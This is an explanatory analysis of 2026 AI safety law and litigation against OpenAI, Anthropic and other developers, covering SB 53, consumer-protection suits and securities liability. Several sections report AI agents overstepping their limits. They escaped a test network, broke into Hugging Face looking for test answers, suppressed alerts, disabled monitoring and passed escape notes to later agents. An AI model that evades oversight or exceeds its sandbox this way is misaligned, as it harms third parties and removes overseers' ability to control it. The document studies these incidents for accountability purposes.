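OpenAI published its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* on 5 February 2026. The model was the company's first release to be rated "High" in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's framework, a model with this rating removes existing obstacles to large-scale cyber operations, for example by carrying out whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

OpenAI was not certain that the model could do this. It applied the rating as a precaution because GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass its thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests. In one test, where models attack simulated computer networks, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 of 15 scenarios, and its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, succeeded in 8.

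The rating triggers the safeguards in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm. For High cybersecurity, the framework's table of safeguards requires protection against theft of the model and, before outside release, against criminal users. It also requires safeguards "against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model acts against its developer's intentions, and one that is also good at hacking might disable the company's monitoring.

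According to the column on dangers, a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's handling of every other risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The framework defines this condition as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long series of actions sufficient for something like a cyberattack.

OpenAI described extensive safeguards against criminal users of GPT-5.3-Codex, but it did not claim to meet the misalignment standard. It monitored employees' use of the model only after the fact. OpenAI uses a Safeguards Report to show that its precautions are sufficient, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a report on the risks of internal use.

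OpenAI explained this in a note in the system card. It had "recently realized" that the framework was ambiguous and could suggest that every model rated High in cybersecurity needed misalignment safeguards for internal use. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, but it also had no robust test for it and relied on substitutes.

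Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project argued OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. The group said OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". It said the model had not demonstrated long-range autonomy in the substitute tests and that OpenAI's internal experts agreed.

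### What the framework required

The Midas Project's reading fits the safeguards column better. That column limits the requirement to large-scale internal deployment, so its drafters evidently could add a condition when they wanted one, but it does not mention autonomy. Elsewhere, OpenAI's framework lists claims that the company might use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model, including that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI should have made its argument about autonomy in a Safeguards Report, instead of treating it as a reason not to need one.

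OpenAI can answer that the column calls the safeguards "risk-specific" guidelines. Misalignment safeguards would address only one danger in that row, the one that arises in conjunction with autonomy. On this reading, a model without autonomy does not create that danger, so it does not need those safeguards.

In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the new text "probably" required misalignment safeguards when a model rated High in cybersecurity is in large-scale internal use. This supports the Midas Project's interpretation as the more natural one, but the word "probably" also suggests that OpenAI did not invent the ambiguity.

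OpenAI's position on the facts is harder to defend than its position on the wording. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability, yet it treated long-range autonomy as absent when it had no reliable way to rule that out either. The evidence in OpenAI's system card is mixed. Results on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing centre saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But Irregular, a security firm, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and executing multi-stage attacks.

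### How SB 53 would apply

OpenAI's revenue is far above SB 53's $500 million threshold, and the company did not dispute in its reply that the law covers it. The attorney general would have to show that the Preparedness Framework is the document the law makes binding. The complaint assumes that it is, and OpenAI assessed GPT-5.3-Codex under that framework.

The stronger charge is failure to comply with the framework. The state would have to prove that the High rating required misalignment safeguards, that OpenAI used the model internally on a large scale, and that the safeguards were missing. OpenAI nearly conceded the last point when it described the limits of its monitoring. The scale of internal use is less clear. In the system card, OpenAI mentions monitoring "all internal Codex usage" through standard tools but does not state how many employees used this model, and the framework's main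 text does not define "large-scale".

The remaining issue is what the framework required. The good-faith exception applies only to statements, so it does not help OpenAI here. A developer that honestly misreads its own framework has still failed to comply with it, although the mistake might justify a smaller penalty.

A court would also have to decide how to interpret an ambiguous framework that the company wrote and the law made binding. In contract cases, courts often interpret unclear terms against the party that wrote them, which would favour the state. When a law imposes a penalty, courts may instead require that the defendant had fair notice of the rule, which would favour OpenAI. The contract approach suits SB 53 better, because a developer that benefits from its own vague drafting has little reason to write a clear framework.

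A charge of making a false statement would be weaker. OpenAI told the public that it had complied, and if the Midas Project is right, that statement was false. But OpenAI also disclosed its interpretation, the weakness of its tests and the limits of its monitoring, so readers of the system card could see what it had and had not done. To defeat the claim of good faith, the state would probably need internal messages showing that OpenAI's staff believed the safeguards applied and presented the text as ambiguous to avoid them.

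A third argument rests on SB 53's rule on changes. If the note in the system card altered the requirement, OpenAI had 30 days to publish a modified framework and justify the change. In the note, OpenAI promised only that future versions would be more explicit. OpenAI would answer that it had clarified the existing requirement rather than changed it.

OpenAI could have avoided the complaint by rewriting one line of its table before the release, without changing the model or its safeguards. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires so little. A developer can choose its own plan and change it, so long as it does not violate the plan or lie about it.

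The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any action on the complaint since. In November 2026 it sued OpenAI over later cybersecurity incidents, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### Whether anyone checks

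SB 53 does not require any agency to test models or inspect developers' records. Developers send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models in internal use, but they write these summaries themselves. The audit requirement dropped from the bill would have followed the advice of an expert group appointed by Newsom, which stressed independent evaluation of safety practices.

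Anthropic, an AI developer that supported the bill, defended the bill's approach in a letter quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The company described the expert group's position as "trust but verify" and argued that SB 53 applies it through disclosure instead of technical rules. It also warned that, without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Anthropic had an interest in the bill passing because it already published a safety framework and detailed system cards, and the law would make its competitors do the same.

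The complaint against OpenAI gives some support to the case for disclosure. The Midas Project could compare the framework with the system card, so it didn't need a leaked file or an inside source. Within five days of the system card's release, the national press was reporting the apparent gap between the two documents. By contrast, until regulators investigated DWS, only its staff could see that it had failed to document its ESG research.

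But this method can only show that a company's documents contradict each other. OpenAI disclosed the facts that the complaint relied on. If it had falsely written that its misalignment safeguards met the High standard, the Midas Project would have found no contradiction. Someone with access to the company, such as an employee, an outside evaluator or a state investigator, would have had to expose the lie.

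Requiring disclosure without inspection may also penalise the developers that disclose most. OpenAI's admissions about its monitoring and tests gave its critics most of their material, and a more guarded developer would have left them out. SB 53 only partly limits this problem, because it requires summaries of risk assessments and their results but allows those summaries to be short. Audits would reduce the advantage of saying less, because an auditor could examine what the developer had not published.

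### OpenAI's call for a stronger law

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the company's research network during a test. According to KQED, they exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, because they reasoned that it might hold the test answers. The incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI revealed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

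The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains the gap. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but only risks of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage qualify as catastrophic. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, even if no one is injured, as long as the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The state could have argued that the breakout met this last definition, and OpenAI could have answered that exploiting a software flaw is not deception. An earlier draft defined some incidents more broadly, but lawmakers later limited them to events that cause actual harm.

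In August OpenAI proposed that SB 53 "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The news came nine days before the legislature's deadline for passing bills that year, which left almost no time for an amendment. On 9 September, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener considered the gap a mistake.

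The review the law requires will not necessarily close the gap. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. These definitions determine which companies the law covers, but the review does not have to consider which incidents those companies must report.

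OpenAI's proposal is weak evidence of its commitment to safety. Asking for a stricter law places little burden on a company unless the law passes, and OpenAI made the request when it was already under pressure over the hack. It would be more convincing if OpenAI supported a specific bill that required audits or raised the penalty.

### New York and the European Union

New York's legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. As passed, the bill required developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, whereas SB 53 usually allows 15 days. It also protected contractors who report dangers, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. Before signing the bill that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. The changes cut the maximum penalties, which also apply to false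 statements, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer that repeats a false claim therefore risks a larger penalty in New York than in California, where the maximum doesn't rise for repeat violations.

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines, but for a different kind of falsehood. If the developer of a general-purpose model intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect or misleading answer to a European Commission request for information, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, several hundred times California's limit for a single violation.

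That fine does not apply to a false safety claim in an advertisement or a blog post. A consumer authority would have to challenge such a claim under the rules on misleading commercial practices that applied to KLM. But the Commission can ask a developer for the evidence behind a public claim. If the claim was false, the developer must admit it, refuse to answer, or mislead the Commission, and it can be fined for refusing or misleading. California's attorney general can also demand documents in an investigation, but SB 53 has no comparable penalty for an answer that misleads the state about an ordinary safety test.

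### Federal pre-emption

Congress could override SB 53, because a valid federal law takes precedence over a conflicting state law. By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The California Attorney General's Office lobbied against the ban. It failed in July, before Newsom signed SB 53. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and as of early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding SB 53.

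Depending on its wording, a future federal law could replace SB 53 and still leave California able to act against false safety claims. A ban on state laws about frontier AI would remove the duty to publish a framework and the $1 million penalty, but it might not affect the UCL, which applies to every kind of business.

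## California and Florida against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about how safely it tests its most advanced models. Florida had sued OpenAI in June over the company's claims that its chatbot, ChatGPT, was safe and reliable. The watchdog group that complained earlier about GPT-5.3-Codex could only ask the state to act, whereas an attorney general can demand documents and ask a judge for penalties. Neither state has proved its case, so their claims about OpenAI's conduct remain allegations except where the company has admitted them.

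California's suit centres on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's account in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said that they accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI acknowledged the breakout in a report on 26 August, so the attack is largely undisputed, and the deception claim depends on what OpenAI had told people beforehand.

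### The letter from 15 attorneys general

Other states responded first. On 3 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other attorneys general, including those of Florida and Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They warned that the company might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws, but did not identify any false statement. They asked OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt models to carry out complex attacks until it could show that they were under control. They also demanded that it not punish whistleblowers.

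A letter cannot force a company to stop testing. A long halt would also deprive a developer of the tests it needs to know whether its own statements about a model's hacking ability are true.

The attorneys general's more consequential demand was that OpenAI preserve eleven categories of records, including staff concerns about testing safeguards and any notes in which an agent had explained to later agents how to escape the company's controls. A court could sanction OpenAI if it destroyed such records after receiving the letter. The investors who sued Boeing lost most of their claims because they could not show what executives knew. Records of this kind might show what OpenAI's executives knew.

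All 15 signatories are Republicans and Bonta is a Democrat, so state enforcement against OpenAI is less likely to stop after one election than the SEC's cases against public companies, which fell sharply under new leadership.

### Bonta's investigation

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state alleges that OpenAI responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office.

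Xinhua reported that during the investigation, OpenAI told Bonta's staff about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents in testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta complained that the company withheld the details his office needed to evaluate the incidents, according to a CNBC article reposted in Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026).

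Outsiders learned of the 80 incidents only because a public authority asked. The gap between 27 and 80 does not prove deception by itself, because the two counts may use different definitions and some incidents may have been trivial. If OpenAI presented the 27 as a complete list, the list was false. If it published some cases and said nothing about the rest, the state would have to argue that readers took the list to be complete.

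### The assurances that California calls misleading

The first three rows of the table below come from the introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The last row comes from a summary of the complaint in Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026).

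| OpenAI's assurance, as the state describes it | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It monitored its models robustly and kept experiments under constant oversight | For weeks it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and it learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later |
| It tested models in secure environments that they could not break out of | The environment was "flawed and exploitable", and OpenAI lost control of agents over 80 times during testing |
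| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It deliberately left out or removed the protections of its released models while training and experimenting |
| Its Preparedness Framework called for continuous, robust monitoring | It did not put that monitoring in place |

The state's best evidence is about monitoring, because OpenAI itself says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. A company that watches its experiments constantly should notice hundreds of agents attacking another firm for more than two days. OpenAI could reply that monitoring isn't guaranteed to catch everything, but that reply would be weaker if staff had already seen the monitoring fail. The 15 attorneys general quoted a press report that monitoring had been disconnected in some earlier tests.

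Bonta also relies on later events. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The disclosure does not show what the company knew before July, but it is relevant to any assurance OpenAI has repeated since.

The allegation about removed safeguards supports a deception claim only if OpenAI led people to believe that the protections stayed on. Developers often switch off a model's protections during a test to find out what a criminal could do after getting past them. The allegation may matter more to whether the company was careless, because a model without its usual protections needs a more secure test environment.

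Much will depend on OpenAI's exact words, which the complaint's introduction mostly paraphrases. OpenAI could defend "appropriate safeguards" as an opinion because the phrase is vague, but "constant oversight" describes a practice, and the company's logs should show whether it took place.

OpenAI can also point out that it wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card in February that it monitored employees' use of the model only after the fact. Anyone who read that document would not have expected constant supervision. But few ChatGPT subscribers read system cards, and the Amsterdam judges did not let KLM correct a confident heading with weaker text on the same page.

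### The three branches of the Unfair Competition Law

A plaintiff suing under the UCL needs to prove only one of three things: that a practice was unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. To prove a fraudulent practice, the state has to show only that the public was likely to be deceived, not that OpenAI intended to deceive it. Unfairness concerns conduct and doesn't require a false statement. California courts have used several tests for unfairness, including one that weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness.

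The unlawful branch lets a plaintiff treat a breach of almost any other law as a breach of the UCL. The state could use it to base a claim on SB 53's duty to follow a published framework. The allegation that OpenAI neglected the monitoring in its Preparedness Framework would fit such a claim well.

It is unclear whether California has made that claim. The complaint's title page cites the UCL and the Civil Code section on public nuisance, but neither it nor the introduction mentions SB 53. News reports by the Associated Press, Xinhua and Headwaters Wire do not mention it either. The state is apparently not seeking SB 53's own penalty, since the reports give only the UCL's much lower figure.

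| Claim | What the state must prove | Required state of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCL: fraudulent practice | OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public | None | $2,500 per violation |
| UCL: unfair practice | The conduct was unfair under the test the court adopts | Usually none | $2,500 per violation |
| UCL: unlawful practice | OpenAI broke another law | Whatever the other law requires | $2,500 per violation |
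| Public nuisance | OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right the public shares | Depends on the conduct | None; a court orders the nuisance removed |
| SB 53: false statement | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | The statement was unreasonable or not in good faith | $1 million per violation |
| SB 53: broken framework | OpenAI did not follow its published framework | None | $1 million per violation |

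Unlike SB 53, the UCL's deception branch does not require the state to connect OpenAI's statements to catastrophic risk, and it does not let OpenAI rely on a good-faith exception. But under the UCL, the state has to answer the First Amendment defence that Nike raised against Kasky.

Consumer law also doesn't fit the facts well. It protects OpenAI's customers, but the July attack harmed another company. A ChatGPT subscriber might never have thought about where OpenAI tests its unreleased models, and may have received the service he paid for. Bonta has an easier case with business customers who asked about OpenAI's security before giving it sensitive data.

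### Public nuisance

The nuisance claim addresses that mismatch because it concerns danger to the public at large and does not depend on what OpenAI said. It therefore also avoids most of the First Amendment argument. In this respect it resembles the FTC's unfairness charge against Volkswagen.

A court is more likely to order a company to remove a nuisance if the danger continues. The California Attorney General alleges that the danger does continue, and lists other targets of OpenAI's agents, including foreign government databases of health information and OpenAI's own critical systems. OpenAI can answer that it has since built more isolated test environments, tightened internet access and added monitoring. If those measures work, it will argue that there is little left for a judge to order.

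An order would also be difficult to draft. "Test your models safely" would be too vague to enforce, and the judges in KLM's case refused a general ban partly for that reason. A more specific order might require OpenAI to cut the test network off from the internet or to let an independent monitor review each loss of control. Such a monitor would restore, for one developer only, some of the outside checking that lawmakers removed from SB 53 when they dropped its audits.

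Bonta had previously negotiated with OpenAI for assurances about safety. When the company restructured in October 2025, he announced in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". He now accuses OpenAI of putting growth first. A court order with precise duties would be easier to enforce than such a general commitment, because a court can hold a company in contempt for disobeying it.

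### What California could collect

The state wants $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit parent) and OpenAI Group PBC (the company that runs the business). It also asks for restitution, meaning the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, and for any profits OpenAI made from the alleged violations.

The total penalty depends on what a judge counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counts once, the two defendants' combined maximum is $400,000. California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received a misleading message, in which case one million recipients in California would raise the maximum to $5 billion. A judge may set a much lower amount per violation, and the state would have to show that a misleading statement about testing reached that many people.

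One violation of SB 53 can carry as large a penalty as 400 UCL violations by one defendant, but the penalty for a false statement does not clearly increase as more people read it. The UCL therefore deters false claims in mass advertising more strongly, while SB 53 is the stronger deterrent for technical reports that only a few hundred specialists open.

Restitution may be difficult because nobody knows whether, or by how much, OpenAI's statements about its laboratories raised the price subscribers paid for its chatbot. Volkswagen's buyers, by contrast, could show that they had paid extra for clean emissions.

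### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions.

The first point is a reasonable answer to the claims about conduct. If no developer can yet contain such models reliably, a judge may hesitate to call OpenAI's precautions unreasonable, but might equally conclude that nobody should run these tests. The point doesn't answer the deception claim well, because a company can mislead people by saying it has a problem under control even if its rivals haven't solved that problem either. Kasky sued only Nike for a similar reason.

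Pusateri's second point is about what OpenAI did after July. Being more open later may reduce a penalty, but it doesn't make an earlier statement true. The state also questions how far the changes went. According to Headwaters Wire, the state alleges that on 25 September OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models, and that the pause ended on 1 October. Even if the pause lasted just six days, the announcement was misleading only if it implied a longer one.

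As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have filed a response in court. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint. The latest news was on 23 November, when The Jerusalem Post's *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures* reported that Bonta had repeated in a newsletter that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags".

### Florida's case over ChatGPT

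Florida sued on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the case the first by any state against OpenAI and Altman, according to Fortune (2026). The suit concerns a product the public already uses, so the same people were allegedly both deceived and harmed.

Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and cites social media posts that assured parents ChatGPT was safe for teenagers. It also describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business. Altman had promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". Florida alleges that the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes or invent information.

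The state counters these claims by alleging that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and made children addicted to a product that collects their data without parental oversight. It also accuses OpenAI of ignoring safety warnings from inside and outside the company.

Some of OpenAI's claims are easier for Florida to attack than others. "Core to our mission" is close to the railway's "safety is a way of life", and OpenAI will probably call it puffery. An assurance that a product is safe for teenagers is more like Firestone's "The Safe Tire", because parents may take it to mean that their children will not be harmed. OpenAI would then need evidence about how ChatGPT behaves with teenagers, including in long conversations about suicide.

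Some of Florida's evidence on reliability is weak. The state cites an international study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events. That figure covers several companies' products and only one subject, so it shows little about ChatGPT's advice on running a farm. A collection of false statements from 47,000 conversations proves that ChatGPT sometimes says absurd things, but doesn't give an error rate. This evidence would still help Florida challenge an advertisement that implied ChatGPT was always right.

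The complaint contains ten counts, according to PPC Land (2026). The main one relies on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, a state counterpart to Section 5 of the FTC Act. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, four times the UCL's maximum. These penalties apply only to wilful violations, but a violation is wilful if the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. If each affected user counted as one violation, 10,000 users would bring the maximum to $100 million.

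Florida also alleges fraudulent misrepresentation, a common-law claim. This usually requires a false statement of material fact, knowledge that it was false, an intention that others rely on it, and harm to someone who did. Florida must therefore find people who relied on a particular assurance and were harmed as a result. A parent who let a child use ChatGPT after reading that it was safe would be a better example than a shooting victim, who may never have seen OpenAI's advertising. The state also pleads negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, which do not depend on a false statement.

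### Naming Sam Altman

California sued only organisations, but Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable. The state alleges that he directed ChatGPT's design and safety policies, chose which features to release and approved the deceptive conduct. A chief executive is not usually liable for everything his company says just because of his position, so Florida needs evidence of Altman's own involvement. He made the "Ph.D. level" claim himself, but his role in a social media post to parents would be harder to prove.

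Altman lives in California, which gives him another defence. Florida must show that his own actions were connected closely enough to the state for its courts to have jurisdiction over him.

Florida also quotes a New Yorker article in which a board member criticised Altman's honesty. An opinion about his character does not show that any particular statement about ChatGPT was false, and a judge may give it little weight.

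Personal liability could deter an executive more than a corporate fine would. Florida says OpenAI's valuation has passed $850 billion, and a $100 million penalty would be about 0.01% of that. Altman could face a judgment personally and would have to testify about what he knew. Executives who expect this may check safety claims more carefully, or they may leave the claims to subordinates and avoid asking questions. The Boeing ruling gives them some reason to avoid asking, because it favoured executives who were told less.

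Boone reported in November that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and adults, and mentioned no ruling in those cases. OpenAI had responded to the suits in October, saying it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model. Florida expressly disclaimed any federal claim, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case out of Florida's courts.

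### A lawsuit built on executives' warnings

On 12 November, four days before Bonta's suit, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in the same San Francisco court. They also used the UCL, but much of their evidence consists of company statements they believe to be true. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies have admitted they are building something that could kill everyone and that they cannot reliably control it.

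The plaintiffs quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who in 2025 put the chance that AI will go "really, really badly" at roughly 25%. A Google DeepMind paper warned of harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Anthropic told prospective investors that the entire insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The plaintiffs ask for a court order, and their complaint's title does not mention damages.

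Unlike Bonta, the nonprofits must prove that they lost money or property, as Proposition 64 requires, perhaps by showing that they spent resources to counter the conduct they challenge. They must also persuade a judge that building such systems is unfair or unlawful, because an honest warning is not deceptive.

Some of the quotations are also weaker evidence than they appear. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Elon Musk compared AI development to "summoning the demon" in 2014, as a warning about the technology in general. Such remarks show that the executives have long taken the danger seriously, but not what a particular company knew about a particular model.

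### Whether honesty about risk becomes expensive

Together, the November suits could give companies a reason to say less. California accuses OpenAI of sounding too reassuring, while the nonprofits use the industry's alarming statements against it. Bonta also relies on warnings, arguing that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable partly because OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, and citing its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. A cautious lawyer might advise an executive to publish neither reassurances nor warnings, much as Nike withheld its responsibility report.

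A clear warning helps a company defend against a charge of deception, because customers who have read that a model sometimes escapes its controls are less likely to believe that it cannot. The warning hurts mainly in claims about conduct, where it helps prove that the company knew of a danger and went ahead. Silence gives limited protection against those claims, since a state can look for evidence of the same knowledge in internal messages. An executive who privately feared a disaster and publicly said nothing would look worse to a judge than one who had spoken openly.

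Saying less did not keep Meta out of the nonprofits' suit, either. The plaintiffs quote its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, only on "safety concerns" and the importance of keeping humans in control, which are milder statements than Amodei's 25%. The plaintiffs sued all five companies because of what the companies build. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish risk summaries, so they cannot lawfully stay silent about everything.

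Companies that disclose risks when the law doesn't require it can still put themselves at a legal disadvantage. No statute required Amodei to estimate the chance of disaster, and a rival who never gives an estimate leaves plaintiffs less to quote. Similarly, SB 53 mostly does not require developers to report incidents that cause no injury, so those who disclose them give plaintiffs evidence that a silent rival does not. Courts could reduce this disadvantage by setting lower penalties for companies that promptly and voluntarily disclose problems and higher ones for companies that conceal them. They could also require plaintiffs to prove what was wrong with a company's conduct, instead of treating a general warning about AI as an admission of fault.

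## Promises to investors and donors: Anthropic's share offering and Musk v. OpenAI

A company that sells shares to the American public for the first time must file a registration statement with the SEC, and it is liable for material errors in that document even if they were honest mistakes. Anthropic filed one in October 2026 that included both assurances about safety and warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Donors to a nonprofit have no comparable protection, so when Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its founding promises, he had to rely on the law of charities.

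Anthropic's offering has closed. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, also had to file a registration statement when it went public in June, raising $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. OpenAI does not appear to have published one by early December, although Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* named two law firms working on its listing. OpenAI may already have submitted a draft, because companies can do so confidentially with the SEC.

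### Liability without intent

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one that the rules required or that was needed to stop the rest from misleading. Unlike investors who sue under Rule 10b-5, they do not have to prove scienter. They usually don't have to show that they relied on the statement either, so they avoid the dispute over reliance that ended the Goldman Sachs class action. Once they prove a material misstatement or omission, the company that issued the shares has few defences. It can show that a buyer already knew the truth, or that the share price fell for other reasons.

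Directors, the executives who signed the document and the banks that underwrote the sale are also liable under Section 11, unless they prove that they investigated reasonably and believed the statements. A director who never asked about a safety programme cannot use this defence, whereas the Boeing ruling favoured executives who knew less.

Section 11 covers only the registration statement. In September, before the filing, City AM ran the headline *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Investors who sue over a claim like that, made only to the press, must do so under Rule 10b-5 and prove scienter.

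To sue under Section 11, buyers must also trace their shares to the registration statement, as the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Alongside the public offering, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of unregistered shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which cannot use Section 11. These shares generally convert into the publicly traded class when the companies sell them to an unaffiliated buyer, and after enough such sales an investor may be unable to prove that the shares he bought were registered.

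### Opinions and forecasts

*Omnicare*, the 2015 ruling on opinions, was a Section 11 case. Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing homes and had written that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks. The Supreme Court protected sincere opinions even though Section 11 does not require intent.

Justice Elena Kagan's opinion let investors sue over a statement of belief if the speaker didn't hold the belief, if the statement contained a false fact, or if it misled by omission. In her example of a false fact, a television maker says it believes its sets have the best picture because they use its patented technology, but the sets don't use it. An omission could mislead if, for instance, a company declared its conduct lawful without revealing that it had never consulted a lawyer. Kagan warned that omissions would be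 hard to plead, because investors must identify particular missing facts, and a reasonable reader does not expect every fact to support an opinion.

Forecasts and promises made in an initial public offering get less protection than later ones, because the statutory safe harbour for forward-looking statements excludes statements made in connection with the offering. A newly listed company has no earlier public forecasts that investors can compare with its results, and it has a strong motive to be optimistic. Judges can still find a forecast immaterial if specific warnings accompany it. A plan to hire outside evaluators would not be false merely because the company later dropped it, but the company would have to defend the plan as an honest one with a reasonable stated basis.

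### Testing Anthropic's statements

The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) described the company's legal structure as consistent with its "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. Anthropic repeated this in *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed the day before the registration took effect. The commitment alone is almost certainly puffery, like Norfolk Southern's "safety is a way of life", but the sentences around it are easier to check. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against the interests of people it affects and a stated public purpose. A separate trust generally chooses most of the board, and Anthropic wrote that it intends the trustees to be financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety and other fields.

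An investor can look up the trustees' careers and finances. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the trust looked like a good body for governance but not for AI safety, and pointed out that the founders and employees together can overrule it. That criticism would support a lawsuit only if the filing had hidden the power to overrule, but the filing disclosed it.

In their suit, the four nonprofits also cite Anthropic's warning that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. This warning is more striking but harder to falsify. According to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic applied it to single insurers and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". Anthropic gave no amount of damage, probability or date. Even if insurers paid for every incident in the next decade, the warning would remain true, because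 it only describes what might happen. Legally, it mostly serves to protect Anthropic, since a shareholder who loses money in a disaster will find it harder to claim that nobody warned him.

A warning can still be misleading if the harm has already happened. In 2023 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Facebook over a risk factor about possible misuse of users' data, because the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. If insurers had refused Anthropic cover for catastrophic harm before November, a bare statement that insurance capacity "may" be lacking would be open to the same objection, though nothing suggests that they had.

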